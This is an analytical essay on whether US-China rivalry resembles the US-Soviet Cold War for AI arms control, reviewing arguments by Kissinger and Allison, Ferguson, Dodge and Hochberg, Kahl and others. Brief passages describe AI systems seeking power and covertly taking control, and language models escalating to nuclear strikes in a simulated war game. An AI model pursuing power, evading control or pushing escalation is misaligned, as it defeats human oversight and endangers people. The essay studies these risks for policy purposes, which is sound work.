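# Does US-China rivalry resemble the US-Soviet Cold War in ways that matter for governing catastrophic AI risk?

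## What the US-Soviet record is and how to compare it with today

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began after the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. For most of those years, each government prepared to fight a nuclear war with the other. From 1963 they also signed agreements, at first on communication and weapons tests and later on missiles. The United States and China are also rivals, and they now lead the world in artificial intelligence. Their talks on AI are at an early stage. According to War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine on military affairs, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents in its account of Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the White House. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.

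Many writers argue that if the United States and the Soviet Union could restrain their most dangerous weapons, the United States and China should be able to restrain dangerous AI. How well this argument holds depends on why the superpowers agreed to those restraints and how many of their reasons apply to the United States and China.

### Three routes to an AI catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, whether through misuse, loss of human control, or a war that AI helps to start. Each of these gives rival governments a different reason to work together.

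Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause mass harm. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison ask whether AI will let individuals or small groups make viruses that kill on a scale only great powers could once reach. Because these attackers would be third parties, the US and China both stand to lose, much as both superpowers stood to lose if terrorists got a nuclear bomb from either arsenal.

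Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and cannot correct. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's argument for this risk. An AI system breaks a task into sub-goals, and because power makes almost any task easier, very different systems would share the sub-goal of gaining it. A sufficiently manipulative system might take control without people noticing. McNamara adds that other experts saw little hard evidence for a danger of this size when he wrote.

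The third route is through the armed forces. An AI system that advises commanders may favor escalation, and one that analyzes intelligence may report a threat that doesn't exist. War on the Rocks reports that in the spring of 2026, during the US military operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models run imaginary nations, while another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. The options ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated, sometimes abruptly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The United States and China both declared in 2024 that humans must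 control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the experiment gave models more authority than either government has said it would. But a model that only advises could still bias the person who decides towards escalation.

### Terms for rivalry and restraint

A structural feature is a lasting property of the relationship between two states, such as the balance of nuclear forces, rather than a choice by a particular leader. The United States held the nuclear advantage through the 1940s and 1950s. Negotiations on strategic weapons began only after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. By contrast, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made a choice at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 when he indicated that he might settle the question of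 intermediate-range missiles separately from the dispute over US missile defences, according to the State Department history *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*. Another general secretary might not have made that choice. An agreement that depended on such a choice is weaker evidence about other rivalries than one that resulted from the balance of forces.

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off. Missile defence is the standard Cold War example. A government that builds interceptors may only want to protect its cities, but its rival fears losing the ability to retaliate and buys more missiles to overcome them. American engineers responded to the prospect of Soviet defences by putting several separately aimed warheads on one missile. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Strategic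 Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, describes the 1972 treaty on missile defences as an attempt to stop this competition before it led to even larger offensive forces.

Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do the other unacceptable harm, whatever the other does first. It already mattered by 1962, when, according to Kissinger and Allison, US intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. By the end of the decade, both countries had forces large enough to absorb an attack and respond in kind.

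Arms control has a wide and a narrow meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) uses the wide one, which covers every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. That includes a telephone line, and Kennedy (1963), in the *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the hotline a "practical step forward in arms control". Under the wide meaning, someone who thinks arms control with China is feasible could have in mind anything from a telephone line to a cap on data centres. The narrow meaning is therefore more useful for the comparison with AI. It covers agreements between rivals that limit weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking compliance. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles and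 provided for inspections, is a clear example.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. One example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for warships and aircraft that meet at close quarters. FAS notes that it did not change the size, weaponry or structure of either navy. War on the Rocks describes such measures as non-binding, and many are, but the hotline agreement was legally binding, even though the US president made it without seeking the Senate's consent. It still counts as a confidence-building measure because both sides entered it freely and it did not limit their capabilities.

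### What Washington and Moscow agreed

In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to hand atomic weapons to an international authority. The two governments made little headway on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war. The main agreements of the following quarter-century were these:

- 20 June 1963, the hotline: the two governments set up a direct communications link between their capitals for use in emergencies.
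- 5 August 1963, the partial test ban: the superpowers and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but kept the right to test underground, as the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* sets out.
- 1968, the Non-Proliferation Treaty: states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those with them promised to pursue disarmament, under a system of inspections that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, describes.
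- 10 April 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention: its members renounced the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, on the basis of identical drafts that, UNODA records, Washington and Moscow had put forward the previous August.
- 25 May 1972, the Incidents at Sea Agreement: the two navies accepted rules to prevent collisions and gave up mock attacks on each other's ships.
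- 26 May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: each side limited itself to 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington.
- 26 May 1972, the SALT I Interim Agreement: for five years the two sides froze their silos for intercontinental missiles, at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, and capped their submarine launch tubes at 710 and 950.
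- 15 September 1987, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers: each government opened an office in its capital to exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile launches, over a dedicated link.
- 8 December 1987, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: the two sides agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692.

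The hotline, the naval rules and the risk reduction centres are confidence-building measures, while the other six count as arms control in the narrow sense. One of those six, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, mainly bound other countries rather than the superpowers. Kissinger and Allison attribute the treaty to the superpowers' position as duopolists, since each would have been less safe in a world with many nuclear states.

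Several of the limits were also loose. When SALT I capped American submarine launch tubes at 710, the United States had 656, and the Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950. The test ban still allowed underground tests, and the weapons laboratories conducted more of them than before. The Congressional Research Service judges that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change its planned nuclear forces, though it also notes that the negotiations were often one of the few channels open between the two governments. The INF Treaty was the first to require the destruction of existing missiles. The Soviet Union later secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention after agreeing to it.

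Arms control progressed in bursts, and wider tensions between the US and the Soviet Union could stop it. The test ban took eight years to negotiate, partly because of technical disputes over verification. SALT II, a successor treaty signed in June 1979, never came into force because President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in early 1985.

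The Interim Agreement expired in 1977. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, a 2010 treaty that continued the limits on long-range weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Every listed agreement that capped the superpowers' own missiles or missile defences has now ended, while the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention remain in force. The caps had some success, since the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years and the INF missiles are gone. Anybody who cites the record as a model for AI needs to say which part they mean, because a hotline, a ban on spreading a technology to others and a cap on one's own best weapons are very different things to ask of a rival. The superpowers took nine years to get from the hotline to the first cap.

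### Comparing technologies and comparing relationships

Much writing on AI and the Cold War compares AI with nuclear weapons and US-China relations with US-Soviet relations without separating the two comparisons. Either could hold without the other. Even if the two rivalries matched in every respect that matters, an AI agreement might fail because neither country could check what the other's software does. The US and China might also disagree too much to reach an agreement, even if AI turned out to be as easy to inspect as a missile silo.

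*The Path to AI Arms Control* moves from comparing technologies to comparing relationships between states. Kissinger and Allison warn that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, it is digital and so hard to observe or count, and it moves too fast for long negotiations. These are all facts about the technology, but their case for talks depends on a claim about the relationship. They argue that the United States and China are the only two AI superpowers and so have the kind of common interests that Washington and Moscow discovered. They do not ask how else the two pairs of states might differ. Fujimoto and Benz give several reasons for using nuclear arms control as a guide to military AI. One is the scale of the danger, which is a fact about the technology. Another is the long record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify, which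 is a fact about a particular pair of states. McNamara is more careful about this distinction. He points out that the leading pair has changed from the United States and Russia to the United States and China, and that Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine could obstruct talks on AI safety, an obstacle unrelated to how AI works.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025), is the fullest survey of the technology comparison. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the open web for English-language texts that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", screened the results by title, abstract and introduction, and followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear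 domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. The 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can still be useful even though, as critics usually object, AI is software, spreads easily, has many civilian uses and belongs largely to private firms. She finds that authors use nuclear history in ways that don't require a close resemblance. Some adapt its concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any state from a bid for AI dominance.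 Others draw warnings from it, as when scholars study the agency that inspects nuclear sites and conclude that a copy of it would not work for AI. The boldest nuclear proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI now.

The finding is persuasive as far as it goes, but the review's selection rules favour it. They would have excluded any work that dismissed the analogy without working through a nuclear case, so the sample consists largely of people who already thought nuclear history worth studying. Hatz also counts Cold War dynamics as part of the nuclear domain, because she thinks nobody can understand the technology's history without them. That is reasonable in a review, but it doesn't separate the US-Soviet relationship from the technology. Ding (2024), a study she covers, comes close to separating them by comparing American nuclear safety cooperation with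 the Soviet Union and Russia to American nuclear safety cooperation with China, so that the partner changes while the technology stays much the same.

More important, the argument that Washington and Beijing can reach agreement because Washington and Moscow did is a forecast, unlike any of the uses Hatz describes. A forecast does need the new case to resemble the old one in whatever produced the result.

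### Three questions for every feature

That requirement can be put as a test for any structural feature of the two rivalries:

1. Do the two cases share it?
2. Did it help or hinder agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union?
3. Would it act the same way on an agreement about AI?

Even a striking similarity between the two rivalries is irrelevant if it made no difference to US-Soviet agreement. If a shared feature was an obstacle and the superpowers reached agreements anyway, its presence today is not enough to rule out agreement. A difference weakens the precedent if the United States and China lack something that helped the superpowers agree, but it improves the prospects if they lack something that got in the way. The last question also requires comparing the technologies, because a feature that made agreement on missiles easier may do little for software.

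The hardest part is establishing what helped. There was only one Cold War, and Hatz relays several authors' warning that history cannot be rerun. The available evidence is the order of events, the reasons governments gave, and the changes within four decades of rivalry. The order of events can mislead, because parity and secure retaliatory forces arrived at about the same time in the 1960s. SALT followed both, so its timing does not show which of them mattered.

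Both rivalries include a fear of a war that neither side wants, at least in what governments declare. The 1987 US-Soviet agreement on risk reduction centres, as reproduced by the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, opens with a joint desire to prevent nuclear war arising from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, and in 2024 it joined the United States in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Declarations are easy to make, and War on the Rocks observes that Beijing also judges AI by what it might do to the Communist Party's security. Still, it is hard to see what either government would gain from a war started by a faulty program.

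The fear also helped the superpowers to agree. The hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy announced it as a way to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The naval agreement followed a run of collisions and threatening manoeuvres in the late 1960s. But the effect of the fear was limited. Washington proposed the naval talks in March 1968, and Moscow did not accept until November 1970. The fear led most directly to confidence-building measures, while the caps on missiles came later, once the balance of forces had changed.

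The fear of accidental war should help reduce the danger of an AI-triggered war in much the same way. A government whose system has misfired wants its rival to know that no attack is under way, and the rival wants to know it too. The incident channel announced in September 2026 fits that pattern. It will be harder to run than its predecessors because a missile launch is a distinct event that both sides can name in advance, whereas an AI incident might be a false intelligence report or a network intrusion that nobody notices for weeks. The fear of accidental war helps much less with misuse and loss of control. The two governments can use a channel to warn each other about a stolen model or a system that has escaped its developer's control, but the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

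## Four views on what the comparison implies for AI

Writers who use the Cold War to judge the prospects for AI agreements disagree about whether the US-China rivalry resembles the US-Soviet one, and about whether the Cold War shows that agreements between enemies are worth having. Among those who see a close resemblance, some recommend arms control and others reject it. Those who stress the differences are also divided, because some differences make restraint easier and others make it harder.

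### The rivalries are alike, so arms control is needed

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison begin with what the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on while they were still enemies. The two governments described their nuclear safeguards to each other because weapons stolen from either arsenal could have threatened both countries. They also agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. Kissinger and Allison point out that some of this happened while both sides were still seeking nuclear superiority, before they had accepted that neither could escape retaliation. That matters for AI because the United States and China are both trying to lead in it now.

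Their argument has three premises:

1. Enemies can restrain a dangerous technology without settling their quarrel if its spread or misuse would endanger them both.
2. The United States and China are the only AI superpowers, because only they have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models.
3. This position gives them a narrow window, since restraints have to come before each society builds AI into its security structure.

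They conclude that the two presidents should start talking about the most dangerous uses of AI at once.

Kissinger and Allison's proposal is modest. They reject pausing AI development, abolishing it, or putting it under a global authority, which they compare to nuclear proposals that failed because they would have required leading states to give up sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use against it. They suggest that the two presidents meet privately and that each explain how he judges the risks, what his government is doing about them, and how it stops domestic companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise on the next round. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would come later.

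Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, takes the comparison much further in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He calls the present rivalry "Cold War II" and compares it with particular periods of the first. He likens the state of the technology to that of 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, but the level of danger to that of 1957 to 1962, a period that ended in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

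The new monopoly Ferguson has in mind is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It had found serious flaws in widely used programs, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. When Ferguson wrote in June 2026, Anthropic had given more than 50 large organisations access to the model so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson thinks that until then, Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack and might move first, most likely against Taiwan.

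His argument runs as follows:

1. The US-Soviet rivalry passed through years of brinkmanship before it reached détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s that brought the first limits on missiles.
2. The United States and China are approaching a similar crisis, with AI as one of the weapons.
3. They don't have to live through the crisis first, because China has reason to bargain while it is behind and the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race.

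Ferguson therefore thinks the two governments should go directly to détente. He wants an arms control agreement that covers AI, and he wants the two countries to use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos, the way the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

Ferguson cites the 2026 war with Iran and the federal debt to support the claim that America cannot afford the race. In the war, the United States killed Iran's supreme leader and wrecked much of its armed forces, but it could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost. Since 2024 the US government has spent more on interest than on defence, and on current projections it will spend twice as much by 2036.

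Ferguson also wants a binding agreement among American developers to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, since criminals and hostile states are sure to use them. A non-proliferation regime would presumably apply the same restriction to Chinese developers, several of which publish their models for anyone to download.

Both works rely on the fact that only two countries lead in AI, but their proposals differ. Kissinger and Allison want the two countries to talk, as the superpowers did at a comparable stage. Ferguson wants binding limits at a moment he compares to the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. He replies that China's present weakness gives it a motive to accept limits, though Stalin's government did not act on the same motive.

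### The rivalries are alike, so Beijing would exploit an agreement

A reader can accept nearly all of that picture of the rivalry and still think a treaty would be a mistake. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) make that case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They first published the argument in July 2026.

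They build on Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote an article called "The Arms Race Is About Politics" in 1972 and a book called *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* twenty years later. According to Dodge and Hochberg, Gray held that adversaries with opposed strategic cultures cannot agree on limits that mean anything, for political reasons. Governments build weapons because they have goals that other governments oppose. A treaty on the weapons leaves the goals untouched, so a government that still wants what it wanted before will look for a way round the treaty. (The middle part of the article, which contains the summary of *House of Cards*, was by the authors' own account largely the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.)

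Applied to China and AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and each wants AI for the power to shape the one it prefers.
2. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would see to it that nobody in China obeyed.
3. China is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, so a slowdown that only one side observed would help it catch up.
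4. The United States and its allies control, for the moment, several inputs that China needs.

Dodge and Hochberg conclude from these that Washington should refuse AI arms control, deny China those inputs as broadly as possible, and develop its own AI as fast as it can.

Dodge and Hochberg use most of their historical examples to support the claim that China would cheat. The Treaty of Versailles limited German armaments after the First World War, and the other signatories knew that Germany was breaking it but lacked the political will to act. Dodge and Hochberg say that during the Cold War the Soviet Union complied very poorly with its agreements, while America's own institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. The secret Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention fits that description well. They see the same habit in trade, accusing China of taking the benefits of agreements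 while using state power to stop other countries from holding it to its obligations.

Dodge and Hochberg think even an agreement to cooperate on peaceful uses is dangerous. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a scheme to share nuclear materials and expertise with other countries for civilian purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg therefore distrust the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. They expect it to spread American technology to China and its allies and to slow the leader down with rules. They note that a few months later Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool for 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group targeted about thirty companies and government agencies and broke into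 roughly four.

The inputs Dodge and Hochberg want to withhold include the machines that print advanced chips, chip designs, specialised packaging and skilled engineers. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They would cut China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off from hardware, software and cloud services. They admit that existing controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of Chinese public tenders found at least eleven organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. They see the leaks as further evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty. But their own policy relies on the same kind of policing, so the leaks count against it too. They answer only that the United States should do the policing properly.

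Dodge and Hochberg disagree most sharply with Ferguson about what follows from China being behind. Both sides agree that it is behind and that this gives Beijing a reason to want limits. Ferguson concludes that a bargain is possible, while Dodge and Hochberg would turn it down because the leader has more to lose from standing still. Which of them is right depends partly on how likely a frightened China is to start a war, a danger that Ferguson discusses at length and Dodge and Hochberg cover only briefly.

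### The rivalries differ, which leaves room for restraint

Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, thinks the Cold War comparison misleads Washington about what it is competing for. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he criticises the Trump administration for treating AI like the space race and the nuclear build-up, as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor".

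Kahl sees the AI rivalry as several contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another. When he wrote in January 2026, American firms controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. But the best Chinese models were already almost as good as the best American ones for many practical jobs, such as translation or routine programming. In a podcast interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he says that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000. He expects American firms to keep their lead in the most advanced AI services, and Chinese firms to do better at selling cheaper systems around the world and putting AI into machines.

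Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe five races between the United States and China. In four of them, the countries compete to invent the best AI systems, bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence services, spread it through their economies, and supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth, which both should stay out of, is a race to the bottom in which each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other.

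Kahl also expects this rivalry to end differently, if it ends at all. Some American hawks, he says, still hope to contain China until it collapses, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. He calls this policy infeasible and probably reckless, because China is a dynamic country with a competent government, and an American attempt to bring it down could lead to war.

Put together, his case is this:

1. AI leadership consists of several contests, and neither country is likely to win them all.
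2. The Chinese state will not collapse under the pressure of competition, as American planners once hoped the Soviet state would.
3. Neither government gains if terrorists use AI to make pathogens or if an AI system escapes human control.

So the United States should prepare for a long competition and, while it lasts, work with China on a short list of catastrophic risks.

Kahl's argument depends less on the contrast with the Soviet case than it first seems to. He contrasts AI with Washington's image of the nuclear build-up, but the build-up itself had no finish line either, and it produced rough parity rather than a winner. His evidence on cooperation comes from the Cold War. In the interview with Chivvis, he describes a "narrow path" like the one the superpowers found when they helped to eradicate smallpox and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kahl and Mitre likewise want guardrails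 like those the United States and the Soviet Union put around their nuclear competition. Kahl argues against trying to win outright because the two rivalries differ, but he thinks talks could succeed because enemies can fear the same thing, as the superpowers did.

Kahl also expects little restraint in AI development. He says the race is "baked in" to the competition between the two states and between the companies, and he doubts that either government would slow its companies down.

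Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and question whether an all-out race exists. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and the superintelligence that might follow it. A race to build either would carry three dangers. As in earlier arms races, a country could lose, or the race could cause a war, for instance because one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. The new danger is that people could lose control of the winning system.

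Racing makes loss of control more likely. It leaves less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It draws money and researchers away from safety work and tempts developers to loosen restrictions on their systems. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for researchers in different countries to help each other. A government that won the race might be unable to control the system it had built.

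Rendall and colleagues combine this danger with a claim about the present:

1. Losing control of superintelligent AI would be a disaster for every country, including the one that built it.
2. The United States and China are not yet in a full race to build it.
3. If each comes to believe that the other is racing, the belief could start the race.

They conclude that the United States should put safety first, both on its own and with China, and avoid provoking a contest that everyone could lose.

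Rendall and colleagues explicitly contrast AI with the Cold War when they claim that there is no full race yet. They find less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They note that the United States has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip exports, which is odd for a government determined to win, even though President Trump declares that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that Americans created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Their own claim is only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a secret programme could leave the same public record.

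The danger of losing control of AI comes from a difference between the technologies, not the rivalries, because a nuclear warhead has no goals of its own. But Rendall and colleagues do draw on the Soviet case for their proposals. During the Cold War, the United States told Moscow about permissive action links, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a safer Soviet arsenal was good for Americans too. They think a country that learned how to align advanced AI would have the same reason to share the method. They prefer this to an international limit on development, since better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually.

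If a full race began, their claim about how the US-China rivalry differs from the Cold War would fail, but the argument for sharing safety methods would still apply and might matter more.

### The technologies or the rivalries differ, so agreement is harder

The same facts about AI can support pessimism. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers written for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organisation RAND. The contributors disagree about many things, but the editors report broad agreement that traditional arms control is "ill-suited for AGI".

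Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in their paper. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses of a technology look nearly the same and both run through the whole economy. A program that coordinates deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Nuclear technology was easier to limit on both counts, since it occupied a narrow niche and needed facilities that outsiders could observe. As premises and a conclusion:

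1. The superpowers could limit nuclear weapons because these stood apart from civilian life and depended on visible facilities.
2. AI has many of the same civilian and military uses, and both countries are building it into everything.
3. A rival therefore could not check a limit on AI without learning military and commercial secrets that no government would reveal.

It follows that a treaty copied from nuclear arms control would fail even between governments that sincerely wanted one.

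Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies whose first task would be to keep military AI recognisable, so that governments could still agree on limits later. Members would agree on ways to do this, such as watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join because members could charge governments higher prices, keep access to valuable markets and get help with the cost of compliance. Because the cartel would not itself set limits, it would be closer to a confidence-building measure than to arms control in the narrow sense.

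It is also hard to decide which AI models to restrict. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position in the world. They argue that AI gains strategic value by degrees. This is a problem for Ferguson's plan to stop the spread of "Mythos-level models", because a model slightly below that level would be almost as useful as one slightly above it, and developers would keep passing that level. Horowitz and Kahn would rather regulate AI sector by sector.

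The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, is also pessimistic but starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that AGI is a winner-takes-all prize. It argues that both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Everyone would share the risk of extinction while only the winner would gain supremacy, so each has a reason to ignore the risk. On this account, mutual fear speeds up the race, whereas the fear of nuclear retaliation encouraged caution. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI gains value gradually, this pressure to race is much weaker, and Kahl's picture of several contests becomes more plausible.

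The experts also disagree about what an AI agreement should achieve. By 1972 the two superpowers shared a specific worry about missile defences and could write a treaty about it. In the RAND and Perry World House papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might make the world more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Negotiators who followed Kreps would want openness about progress, while those who followed Brundage would also want common safety standards and a slower pace. These aims are compatible, but they lead to different treaties.

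Other contributors find the nuclear background more reassuring. James Fearon doubts that AI will free either country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A first strike that destroyed all of a rival's weapons would be enormously complex, nobody could rehearse it in real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements or systems cut off from any network. He worries more about individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Karl Mueller adds that a government that wrongly believed its rival was close to such a strike might attack first, so he advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do.

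These obstacles all come from the technology, but the US-China relationship may add others. According to Kahl, the Biden administration tried repeatedly to start a serious conversation about AI, and Beijing tended to treat each meeting as a favour to be repaid. It would discuss AI and strategic stability if Washington lifted its export controls, or AI and nuclear security if Washington pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took years, and Kahl understands that Xi agreed to it partly as a parting favour to Biden. But Moscow set conditions too, linking the INF Treaty to American missile defences until Gorbachev dropped the demand.

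The pessimism about the technology may not apply to all AI. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concludes that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. These conditions would exclude most everyday software but could cover the largest training projects for as long as they need large data centres.

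### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of losing control a country should accept to stay ahead. Much of it turns on questions of fact:

1. **Is the US-China conflict broader or narrower than the US-Soviet one?** Dodge and Hochberg think the two countries' aims for the world are incompatible. Kahl thinks the United States can protect its way of life without changing China.
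2. **Do nuclear weapons still impose caution, and would they do so in a crisis over Taiwan?** Fearon expects mutual vulnerability to survive AI. Ferguson fears that China will act before it has to find out.
3. **Which country depends more on the other's supplies?** The policy of denial assumes that China needs Western chips and tools more than the West needs anything from China. Ferguson notes that China has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium.
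4. **Do both governments fear the same AI dangers?** Every argument for cooperation assumes that they do to some degree, yet Kahl said in late 2025 that he was not convinced Beijing took the question seriously.
5. **Will the weaker side bargain before it has caught up?** Ferguson thinks China has reason to, although the Soviet Union waited for parity.
6. **How much can hotlines, incident rules and shared safety technology achieve without a treaty?** Rendall and colleagues place more hope in shared safety work than in limits on development.
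7. **Can either government check what the other is building, and can it control the private companies that do the building?** Kissinger and Allison name both problems and recommend talks anyway, while Vaynman and Volpe think the first is serious enough to require something other than a conventional treaty.

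## Ideology, alliances and the breadth of the rivalry

The United States and the Soviet Union competed over how economies should work, who would govern Germany, which side would win in Angola and who would reach the Moon first. They still signed treaties, but disputes on other issues could disrupt the talks, as when the invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances of ratification. If the US-China rivalry is narrower, fewer outside disputes would threaten an AI agreement. Historians and political scientists have argued for years about how narrow the rivalry is, usually by asking whether it amounts to a new Cold War.

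### The dispute over a new Cold War

In *The New Cold War* (2021), the historians Brands and Gaddis count any protracted international rivalry as a cold war, and by that standard the United States and China are in one. But they do not think it repeats the Cold War of 1945 to 1991, which grew out of particular post-war disputes. They think that earlier rivalry stayed peaceful because leaders remembered a world war, nuclear weapons made another one look unwinnable, and each side thought time was on its side. Washington expected containment to frustrate Soviet ambitions, while Stalin expected the capitalist countries to fight each other. Brands and Gaddis doubt that Xi is as patient about Taiwan.

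Melvyn Leffler, a historian of the Cold War, rejects the Cold War label in Defense One's *America's Rivalry With China Is Nothing Like the Cold War* (2019). He argues that the state of the world in 1945 was decisive. Thirty years of war and depression had discredited capitalism, and Communist parties were winning 20 to 40 percent of the vote in France and Italy. Germany and Japan lay in ruins, and nobody could resist Soviet pressure. American planners feared that Stalin would gradually gain control of Europe's and Asia's industry, though they did not expect him to attack. Leffler argues that China has no such openings because strong, wary neighbours surround it and it has no universal ideology to offer them.

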